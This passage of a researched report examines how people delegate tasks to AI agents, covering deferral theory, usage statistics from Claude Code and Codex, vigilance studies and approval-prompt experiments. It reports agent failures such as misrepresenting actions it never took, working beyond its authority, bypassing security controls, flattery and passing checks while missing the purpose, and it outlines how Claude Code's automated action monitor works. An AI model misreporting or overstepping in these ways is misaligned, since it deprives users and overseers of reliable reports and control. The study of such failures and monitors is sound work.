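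A manager can do more about a task's verifiability than about its other characteristics. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it into smaller parts until they can. Suppose half the errors in the agent's contracts are wrong figures, and the manager catches 95% of those in ten minutes by comparing the draft with the winning offer. The manager spends the other fifty minutes on the wording and catches 25% of the errors there. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but checking the figures saves $47.50 a minute and checking the wording only $2.50. A manager with little time should check the contract's figures and then turn to the memo.

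Splitting tasks and arranging checks takes time too, and this overhead could exceed the value of a short, predictable task with low stakes. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe a "complexity floor" below which such tasks can skip the elaborate controls.

### Rules for passing cases on

So far the manager has made one decision for each kind of task. With deferral, the AI passes individual cases to a person, or a person passes them to the AI, following a stated rule.

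The classic version is the reject option, which Chow analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It lets a program that sorts items into categories decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the program should answer only when its probability of being right is more than 1 − c. For example, if c is 0.2, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

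In the cost model, c is the cost of doing the task by hand divided by the loss from an uncaught error. For the contract, c is $640 divided by $20,000, or 3.2%. Without review, the agent should hand back any contract on which its chance of error is higher than 3.2%. It should never hand back the emails, because writing them by hand costs $60.50 and a mistake costs only $50.

Chow's rule treats the person who receives the cases as equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is often wrong about a form that lacks pigment. Under Chow's rule, the program would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues propose an alternative, learning to defer, in which the program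 learns from the decision-maker's record as well as from the correct answers. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the expert, the best rule gives each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. Suppose the program is 70% sure of one case, where the doctor has a 60% chance of being right, and 90% sure of another, where the doctor has a 97% chance. The program should keep the first and pass on the second. Chow's rule with c at 0.2 would do the reverse. To account for the expert's time, Mozannar and Sontag add a penalty for deferring, so a slightly more accurate expert is no longer reason enough to defer.

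They also argue for training the program and the deferral rule together. A program with limited capacity that is trained alone uses that capacity on all cases, including those the expert handles perfectly. If it is trained together with the rule, it can concentrate on the cases the expert handles less well. An AI purchasing agent trained this way could be poor at import contracts and still be more useful to a manager who knows imports well than an agent trained alone.

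Learning to defer requires a record of the expert's decisions on similar cases, which a hospital may have but a manager with a new agent does not. Huang and colleagues object that these methods typically treat the person's accuracy and effort as fixed. A doctor who receives only the hard cases all day may become less accurate than in the recorded decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists later methods for choosing among several experts and for controlling how much work each receives.

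### People who misjudge their own ability

By the same logic, a person deciding what to hand over needs to know their own chance of being right. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested whether people know this well enough. They recruited 449 people online to sort 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing among ten categories for each and earning five cents per correct answer. One group worked alone. A second group knew the AI's overall accuracy and could hand it any image, but without seeing its answer.

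The AI alone was right on 77% of the images, and people alone on 72%. People who could delegate images to the AI reached 74%. That was still below the AI's own score, and the gain over working alone was small enough that it could have been chance. When the AI delegated to people instead, accuracy rose to 87%, close to the 90% that a perfect division of the images would have achieved. Only three of 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

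The AI handed an image to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is Chow's rule with c = 0.283, the average human error rate. The AI had no information about which images a particular person was good at. The gain came from its confidence predicting its own errors fairly well.

People lacked that knowledge on hard images. Among images that most people got right, they delegated the harder ones more often, as they should. Among images that fewer than 70% of people got right, the delegation rate was unrelated to difficulty. In a second experiment, with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty from 1 to 4. The researchers explained to one group that it should delegate any image rated below 4, and applied that rule automatically for another group. Delegation rose from 13% of images to about 34% in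 both groups. Accuracy rose from 75% to only 77% with the explanation and 78% with the automatic rule, and neither result was statistically significantly better than the AI alone.

The participants were willing to use the AI and mostly followed the rule. The problem was their certainty ratings, which barely tracked how often they were right on hard images. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability metaknowledge, or knowing what one knows. In a third experiment, people who saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image delegated no more often and no more accurately than people who saw neither.

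The setting favoured the AI in some ways. Developers had trained it on the same image collection that supplied the test photographs, so its confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. But when Fügener and colleagues lowered the images' resolution until the AI got only 54% right, delegating to people at the best threshold still added nine percentage points. The experiments had no review option and no reward for saving time, both of which matter to the manager. As in the experiments, a manager's guess at h is least reliable for the difficult tasks, where the choice between delegating and doing the work by hand matters most.

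### When the numbers are guesses

People also have to guess how accurate the AI is, and they act on the guess. The more strongly participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) believed the AI would be right, the more they delegated. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable with delegating at the start of a session were more confident in the result at the end, though the result was no more complete or valid.

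Even figures that come from records can be unreliable. Huang and colleagues illustrate how to derive a catch rate with data from a study of clinicians reading chest X-rays. The data for one clinician cover 38 cases, each counted as a success only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts'. The clinician alone succeeded on 44.7% of them, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. If the clinician always started from the AI's answer and redid the work after spotting an error, these figures imply a catch rate of 9.3%. But the clinician with the AI succeeded on only one more case than the AI alone, so one success fewer would have put the catch rate at zero, and one more would have doubled it.

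The manager doesn't need exact figures. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if Chow's rule requires the program to be more than 80% sure, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure. Likewise, for the contract decision, the manager only needs to know whether the catch rate is above 42%. Cases near the threshold are harder. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories.

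A manager can establish that the error rate p is low enough for some tasks but not others. Reviewing the emails would be worthwhile only if more than 22% of batches contained an error. If the manager checks twelve batches thoroughly and finds no error, p is below that level with 95% confidence. For the contract, the threshold is 0.5%, and showing that p is below it would take about 600 flawless contracts. Those checks would also have to catch every error, whereas an ordinary review catches only 60%. Lijo calculates that the example with the ten-hour mistake would take 352 clean drafts. Few managers will ever collect that many, so they should keep reviewing contracts even after a long run of good ones.

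The catch rate is even harder to learn, because it depends on how many errors the manager missed. A company can estimate it by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers find, as experimenters do.

A manager who has to guess the AI's error rate usually loses less by guessing too high than too low. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the AI errs one-tenth as often as it does loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including the losses from missed errors, provided the true error rate is high enough. A worker who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses about seven minutes through unnecessary checking. Lijo also tested overtrust on an AI model that reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When given one-tenth of the true error rate, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and it missed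 a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment did not test people, who may respond less strongly to a stated error rate.

Errors that occur together make large losses more likely, even when the expected loss is the same. Suppose the agent sends a hundred batches of emails. If errors are independent, about two batches go wrong and the company loses about $100. If there is instead a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood something that affects every batch, the expected loss is still $100, but the company could lose $5,000. Twelve clean batches are also weaker evidence that the agent is reliable if all twelve were of the same kind. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) notes that AI errors, unlike people's individual slips, tend to repeat across cases, and that more of these errors go unexamined when people review less. Tomašev and colleagues add that relying on too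 few different AI systems makes failures more likely to coincide.

Shared errors also make spot checks more valuable. *When Should Humans Step In?* recommends reviewing a random fraction of cases in full, and Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, advises reviewing at least a sample of the output from delegated routine tasks. If all hundred batches of emails would contain the same mistake, a ten-minute review of the first can keep it out of all of them. That review saves $9 a minute instead of 9 cents, nearly as much as reading the contract, provided the manager does it before the other batches go out.

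## What people hand over in practice and how it changes with experience

Most people try an agent on something small, see how it goes and adjust. Few estimate beforehand how often it will make mistakes or how often they will catch them. Companies that run agents can see these habits in their usage records. The most detailed records come from programming, where people adopted agents first.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. One covers Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies have built on Claude. Anthropic cannot reconstruct the tasks those actions belonged to. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the records in either set, so Claude classified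 them.

### Longer turns, fewer approvals, more interruptions

In Claude Code, a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

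By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers who approve every step can reject an action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises lawmakers against requiring approval of every action.

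An interruption shows that the user was watching, but often there was no mistake to correct. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so if the same mix holds for them, they step in to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. When they don't interrupt, the records don't show whether they were watching and satisfied or not watching at all.

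Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Among agents built by other companies, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but even a share that low could mean that many tasks include an irreversible step. An agent buying boxes might read and compare for a hundred steps, then take one irreversible step by sending the contract.

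### Other explanations for the change

The rise in auto-approval could occur without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using the product, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40%. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start. Following the same users over time would show whether the rise comes from people changing their habits or from differences in who keeps using the product.

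The tasks people delegate also change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. A user who insists on approving every change to a live website may well let an agent draft a report unattended.

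In the same research, Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on five levels from novice to expert. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve, a difference of 140%. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each level of expertise added 9% more actions, or about 41% from novice to expert. Those factors therefore explained much of the difference, but not all of it. This is only indirect evidence about the auto-approval curve, because expertise in a subject is not the same as experience with an agent.

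The product also affects how much people delegate. In its June 2026 report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared similar work in Claude Code and in its chat and office products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in the chat and office products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude had more latitude in Claude Code even when the same model did the work. Some of the rise in auto-approval may likewise come from users changing a default they never liked or tiring of approval prompts.

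The rise in interruptions is ambiguous too, because Anthropic counts them per turn, and longer turns give users more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained twelve actions and newcomers' five, as with experts and novices, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. Users who auto-approve actions also never see a prompt where they could refuse, so they can object only by interrupting. Counting refusals and interruptions together, per action, would show whether experienced users object more often or just interrupt instead of refusing.

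Anthropic's account is still plausible for many users, and its engineers describe such a change in interviews. But the curves do not show how much a typical person changes, or that experienced users supervise as well as newcomers do.

### What agents can do and what people allow

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that capability was not the only cause. Another is that, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain those two changes even if there were no overhang.

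Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures a task's difficulty in human working time, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. An agent that did five hours' worth of human work in 42 minutes would produce both figures without any gap between capability and use.

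The 50% threshold also matters, since few people would hand over a contract to a model that fails half the time. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On this curve, the model succeeds with probability p at a task length of h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls (METR, 2026). In February 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%, which imply roughly three minutes at 95%.

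That last number is a long extrapolation, and METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March. METR also had few long tasks to test, although in January it had increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Still, a user who needs 19 results out of 20 to be right has good reason to delegate much shorter tasks than the 50% figure suggests, so some of the apparent overhang may be ordinary caution.

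The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, began requesting much larger tasks. Anthropic suggests that turns may have shortened because the user base doubled in about a month and because holiday hobby projects ended. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each Codex request. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Heavier use explains part of this increase, since someone who sends more requests is more likely to send a large one. The figures also measure what people requested, whether or not Codex completed it.

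### What engineers kept for themselves

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is based on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them and an analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. The engineers delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained or low-stakes, such as throwaway code. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. One did not use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, because explaining them would take too long.

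Most of these habits fit the cost model, but boredom also mattered a great deal, and the model leaves it out. The engineers said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing. One engineer was less likely to use Claude on more exciting tasks.

Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* reported using Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. That was the lowest answer available, so a person who could delegate nothing would choose the same answer as one who could delegate a day's work a week. Respondents also differed on whether "fully" ruled out a quick check.

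The transcripts show that people handed over longer stretches of work between February and August 2025. The average longest run of consecutive actions in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also became harder, so easier work does not explain the change. Planning and design, which the engineers said they kept for themselves, grew from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use. Several engineers said the limits of what they delegate keep changing.

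Anthropic's staff are unusual users, and they answered questions about their employer's product without anonymity. But the 400,000 Claude Code sessions from the wider public show a similar division of labour. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions as well, compared with eight when the user kept control of the details.

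Claude users' estimates of what AI could do are higher than the engineers' answers about full delegation. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's June 2026 report, respondents estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. About 33% answered 30–60%, 14% answered 60–90% and 4% said nearly all, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. That headline overstates the result, because half of the respondents put the share at 30% or more, and many of them may have meant well under half.

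### Several agents at once

Some of Anthropic's engineers already kept a few copies of Claude running all the time. Johnston and colleagues measured how common this is among Codex users by counting tasks in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June 2026, about 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never ran two tasks at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 11% never did, and 29% ran five or more at once at some point.

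The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. For employees at the 99th percentile, agent time recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents working in parallel. OpenAI's workers have no usage limits, get training and know the models well. Johnston and colleagues say these workers do not represent a typical organisation today, but may show what will happen where adoption faces few obstacles. The overlapping tasks show how much work these employees delegated, but not how closely anyone followed it.

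People also increasingly write instructions once and reuse them. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one "skill", a stored set of instructions and tools for a recurring job, rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June. A purchasing manager could store the company's rules for comparing suppliers this way, but any mistake in the rules would then apply to every purchase.

### Doing the work, leading it and having the final say

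Usage records cover people who have already chosen an agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults with some AI experience how much of a task they would want AI to do. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (the AI does none of the task) to 4 (it does all of it). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

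Participants also rated how much collaboration a task needed and how far the AI should lead. Those who wanted the AI to lead more also wanted it to do more of the work. But once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust, leadership and other factors, the amount of collaboration participants thought necessary had no clear relationship with how much they wanted the AI to do. A person can want an agent to do nearly all the work of planning a trip and still want to talk it through at every stage. Asking only how much automation people want would therefore not show how much they want to collaborate.

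Some participants said in their written answers that they wanted the final say. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of consequential decisions. Yet only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the last word. Other participants may have assumed they would have the final say, but the survey had no rating question on authority to check this. Participants also got the written question only if they wanted the AI to do at least some of the task.

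### Failures and the work they return

Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not want. They excluded general complaints and cases in which the agent simply could not solve the problem. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 types and seven groups.

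| Group | Typical failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | Works outside the task, or takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Sounds too certain, flatters or gives in to the user | 6.8% |
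| Exposure of information | Discloses private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes the check but misses the purpose | 1.9% |

These shares describe what people post about, mostly in programming communities. To find out what people experience, the researchers showed each of 73 frequent agent users short scenarios covering five types of failure. The resulting ranking of failures bore no relation to the one from Reddit. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure unaided. Only 1 of the 14 people asked about agents exposing private information reported it.

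Participants rated the most severe types of failure, including bypassing security controls and taking consequential steps without permission, as the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether participants would catch such failures. But they suggest that the figure on private data is low partly because people can report only the leaks they discovered.

Failures create work that the cost model leaves out. When one participant's agent changed more than the task called for, the participant inspected every change, discarded them all and redid the fix by hand. They then wrote stricter limits into the agent's instructions and started checking changes themselves instead of trusting its summary. Yet they rated the failure only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again. Across all groups of failures, rewriting the agent's instructions was the most common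 longer-term response, at 36%. People tended to add manual checks after misrepresentation and to restrict an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority.

### Whether trust follows reliability

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system more where it is more reliable. Trust also affects what people are willing to hand over. Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with almost half a point more desired automation. People who had already used AI for a particular task also wanted it to do more of that task.

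People seem to trust AI gradually more as they use it. One Anthropic engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. Others preferred to use Claude for work they knew well, where they could recognise a bad answer. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

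Errors can destroy trust, but they don't always. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperformed humans. In Mittal and colleagues' study, people who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and were more willing to delegate afterwards than people who had only read about it, perhaps because having repaired the damage once made it less frightening. But the study recruited frequent users, so it missed people who had given up on agents after a bad failure. An agent bypassing security controls put people off delegating more than other failures did.

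Some evidence suggests that people who hand over more per prompt tend to get better results, probably because they know the subject. Of the sessions by users whom Claude rated as novices, 15% ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests. The figure was 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above, whose prompts also set off more actions. These results don't show that the more experienced users can tell a task Claude will do well from one it will do badly. Participants in Fügener and colleagues' image experiments were poor at a similar judgement, recognising which hard images they would get wrong themselves.

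Trust may also drift away from reliability, because a manager learns about an agent's errors mostly by catching them. The error rate the manager sees is therefore the true rate multiplied by the catch rate. In the invented tasks of the cost model, the agent makes errors in 10% of reconciliations and the manager catches 80% of them, so the manager sees errors in 8% of reconciliations. The agent makes errors in 30% of hard memos, but the manager catches only 30% of those, so the manager sees errors in 9% of memos. The two tasks look about equally safe to delegate, although the agent is wrong three times as often on the memos. If the manager then stops reviewing, they see no errors until a supplier or customer complains.

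## How well people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it

An approval prompt stops a dangerous action only if the person recognises the danger, and the prompt may come after hundreds of harmless requests to open a file or run a test. Psychologists began studying jobs like this in the 1940s. They found that attention falls during long periods of monitoring, that people often overlook rare things, and that they check a machine less when it behaves consistently.

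### Long watches, rare targets and steady machines

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated their job with a clock-like pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched it for two hours and had to report the double jumps. Detection fell steeply in the first half-hour and then more slowly, a result Mackworth published in 1948 (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

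Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). A notice telling users to review each command carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may get worse at telling a double jump from an ordinary step, want more certainty before reporting one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has challenged the first explanation. The difference matters for approval prompts because clearer wording can help someone who is looking but unsure, but not someone who has stopped looking.

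People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for targets in a mock baggage-screening task missed 7% of them when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more when what they're looking for is rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where cancer was common. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during normal screening, where cancer is rare.

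Probably fewer than 1% of approval prompts involve a really dangerous action. In a luggage-screening game, players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for each particular item, not for banned items as a whole. Dangerous actions by agents also come in many kinds, such as deleting the wrong folder or emailing the wrong customer, and each kind is rarer than dangerous actions overall.

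The third line of research concerns people who supervise a machine while doing something else. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

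After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the routine was. Agent users are mostly in the first situation, because they answer prompts while thinking about their own work, and the agent usually asks about the same sorts of harmless action.

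### When clicking through makes sense

Even someone who could read every prompt carefully may have a good reason not to. Suppose 1 prompt in 500 is dangerous and each prompt takes 20 seconds to read. The reader spends about 2.8 hours per dangerous prompt, or 5.6 hours per catch if they notice half of them. At the cost model's rate of $1 a minute, each catch costs about $333, so reading is worthwhile only if a dangerous action would cost the reader more than that on average. It may cost less for a programmer working on a hobby project with hourly backups.

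Catching a dangerous action takes as much checking for an employer as for an individual, but the employer usually has more to lose. If 1,000 employees each answer 100 prompts a day, and each gets about one dangerous prompt per working week, the company gets about 200 a day. Most employees could approve prompts without reading them for months and not cause a disaster, but the company could still have one every week.

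If all the dangerous prompts are among the tenth that delete, send or change something, a person who reads only that tenth spends about 17 minutes reading for each dangerous prompt they encounter, and about 33 minutes for each one they catch.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully in general, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought that answering prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, and people who click without reading may not realise how often they do it.

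### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and measured whether they would catch a dangerous command. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text differed, so approving it did no damage.

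Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. The other two numbers in the table are calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
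|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These testers would have added almost nothing as a second check after auto mode. If they had reviewed the commands it let through, and had refused the same ones as before, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943. They refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

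Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate did not change. The decline resembles the one Mackworth found, but tiredness cannot explain most of the misses, because about 83% of the testers who saw a dangerous command early approved it. Many may have expected the prompts to be harmless or not understood the command. The early and late figures also come from different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the timing at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

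There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results a week before starting to make auto mode the default. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so some testers may have read the command and reasonably decided it could do no harm there. Users might be more careful with their own projects, or less careful when nobody is evaluating them. Each session had only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether catching one makes people more careful with the next.

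An independent experiment found people much more willing to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people asked to approve or refuse every action blocked the overreaching ones 59.6% of the time, spending about eight seconds on each prompt.

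The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Yan's participants read descriptions in ordinary language, finished the simulated day in a few minutes and met something questionable in more than a third of the prompts. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single command in a longer session. Approving an action in Yan's experiment was also not always a mistake. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. The catch rate from one experiment is therefore of little use in predicting the rate for another kind of work, and a company that relies on prompts would have to measure its own.

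### What approval rates and field records can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve reflexively. Many probably do, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If 1 action in 500 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous action and nothing else would still approve 99.8%.

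The rejected plans do show that users will push back when they disagree with something. But users may find more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command, because a plan settles many questions that the request left open, while a command often just carries out a step they have already accepted. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried it out. A user might reject a harmless plan just to add a requirement.

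Plans may also be easier to judge than commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A command to delete a folder is routine or disastrous depending on what the folder contains and why the agent wants to delete it. A good plan at least states the purpose. But researchers would have to plant comparable dangers in plans and commands to find out whether people catch more of them in plans.

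Many users see few approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, a prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, and some reports involved both problems.

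Anthropic's evidence that auto mode reduces harm in real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. The company had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

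These percentages do not measure the risk of an ordinary session, because they leave out how often the safety system flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Users also choose their own mode, and those doing the riskiest work may prefer to approve each action. The grading model may also have made mistakes, although the same model graded both groups.

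### Automated checks in place of prompts

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without a check. For most other actions, a separate model reviews the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

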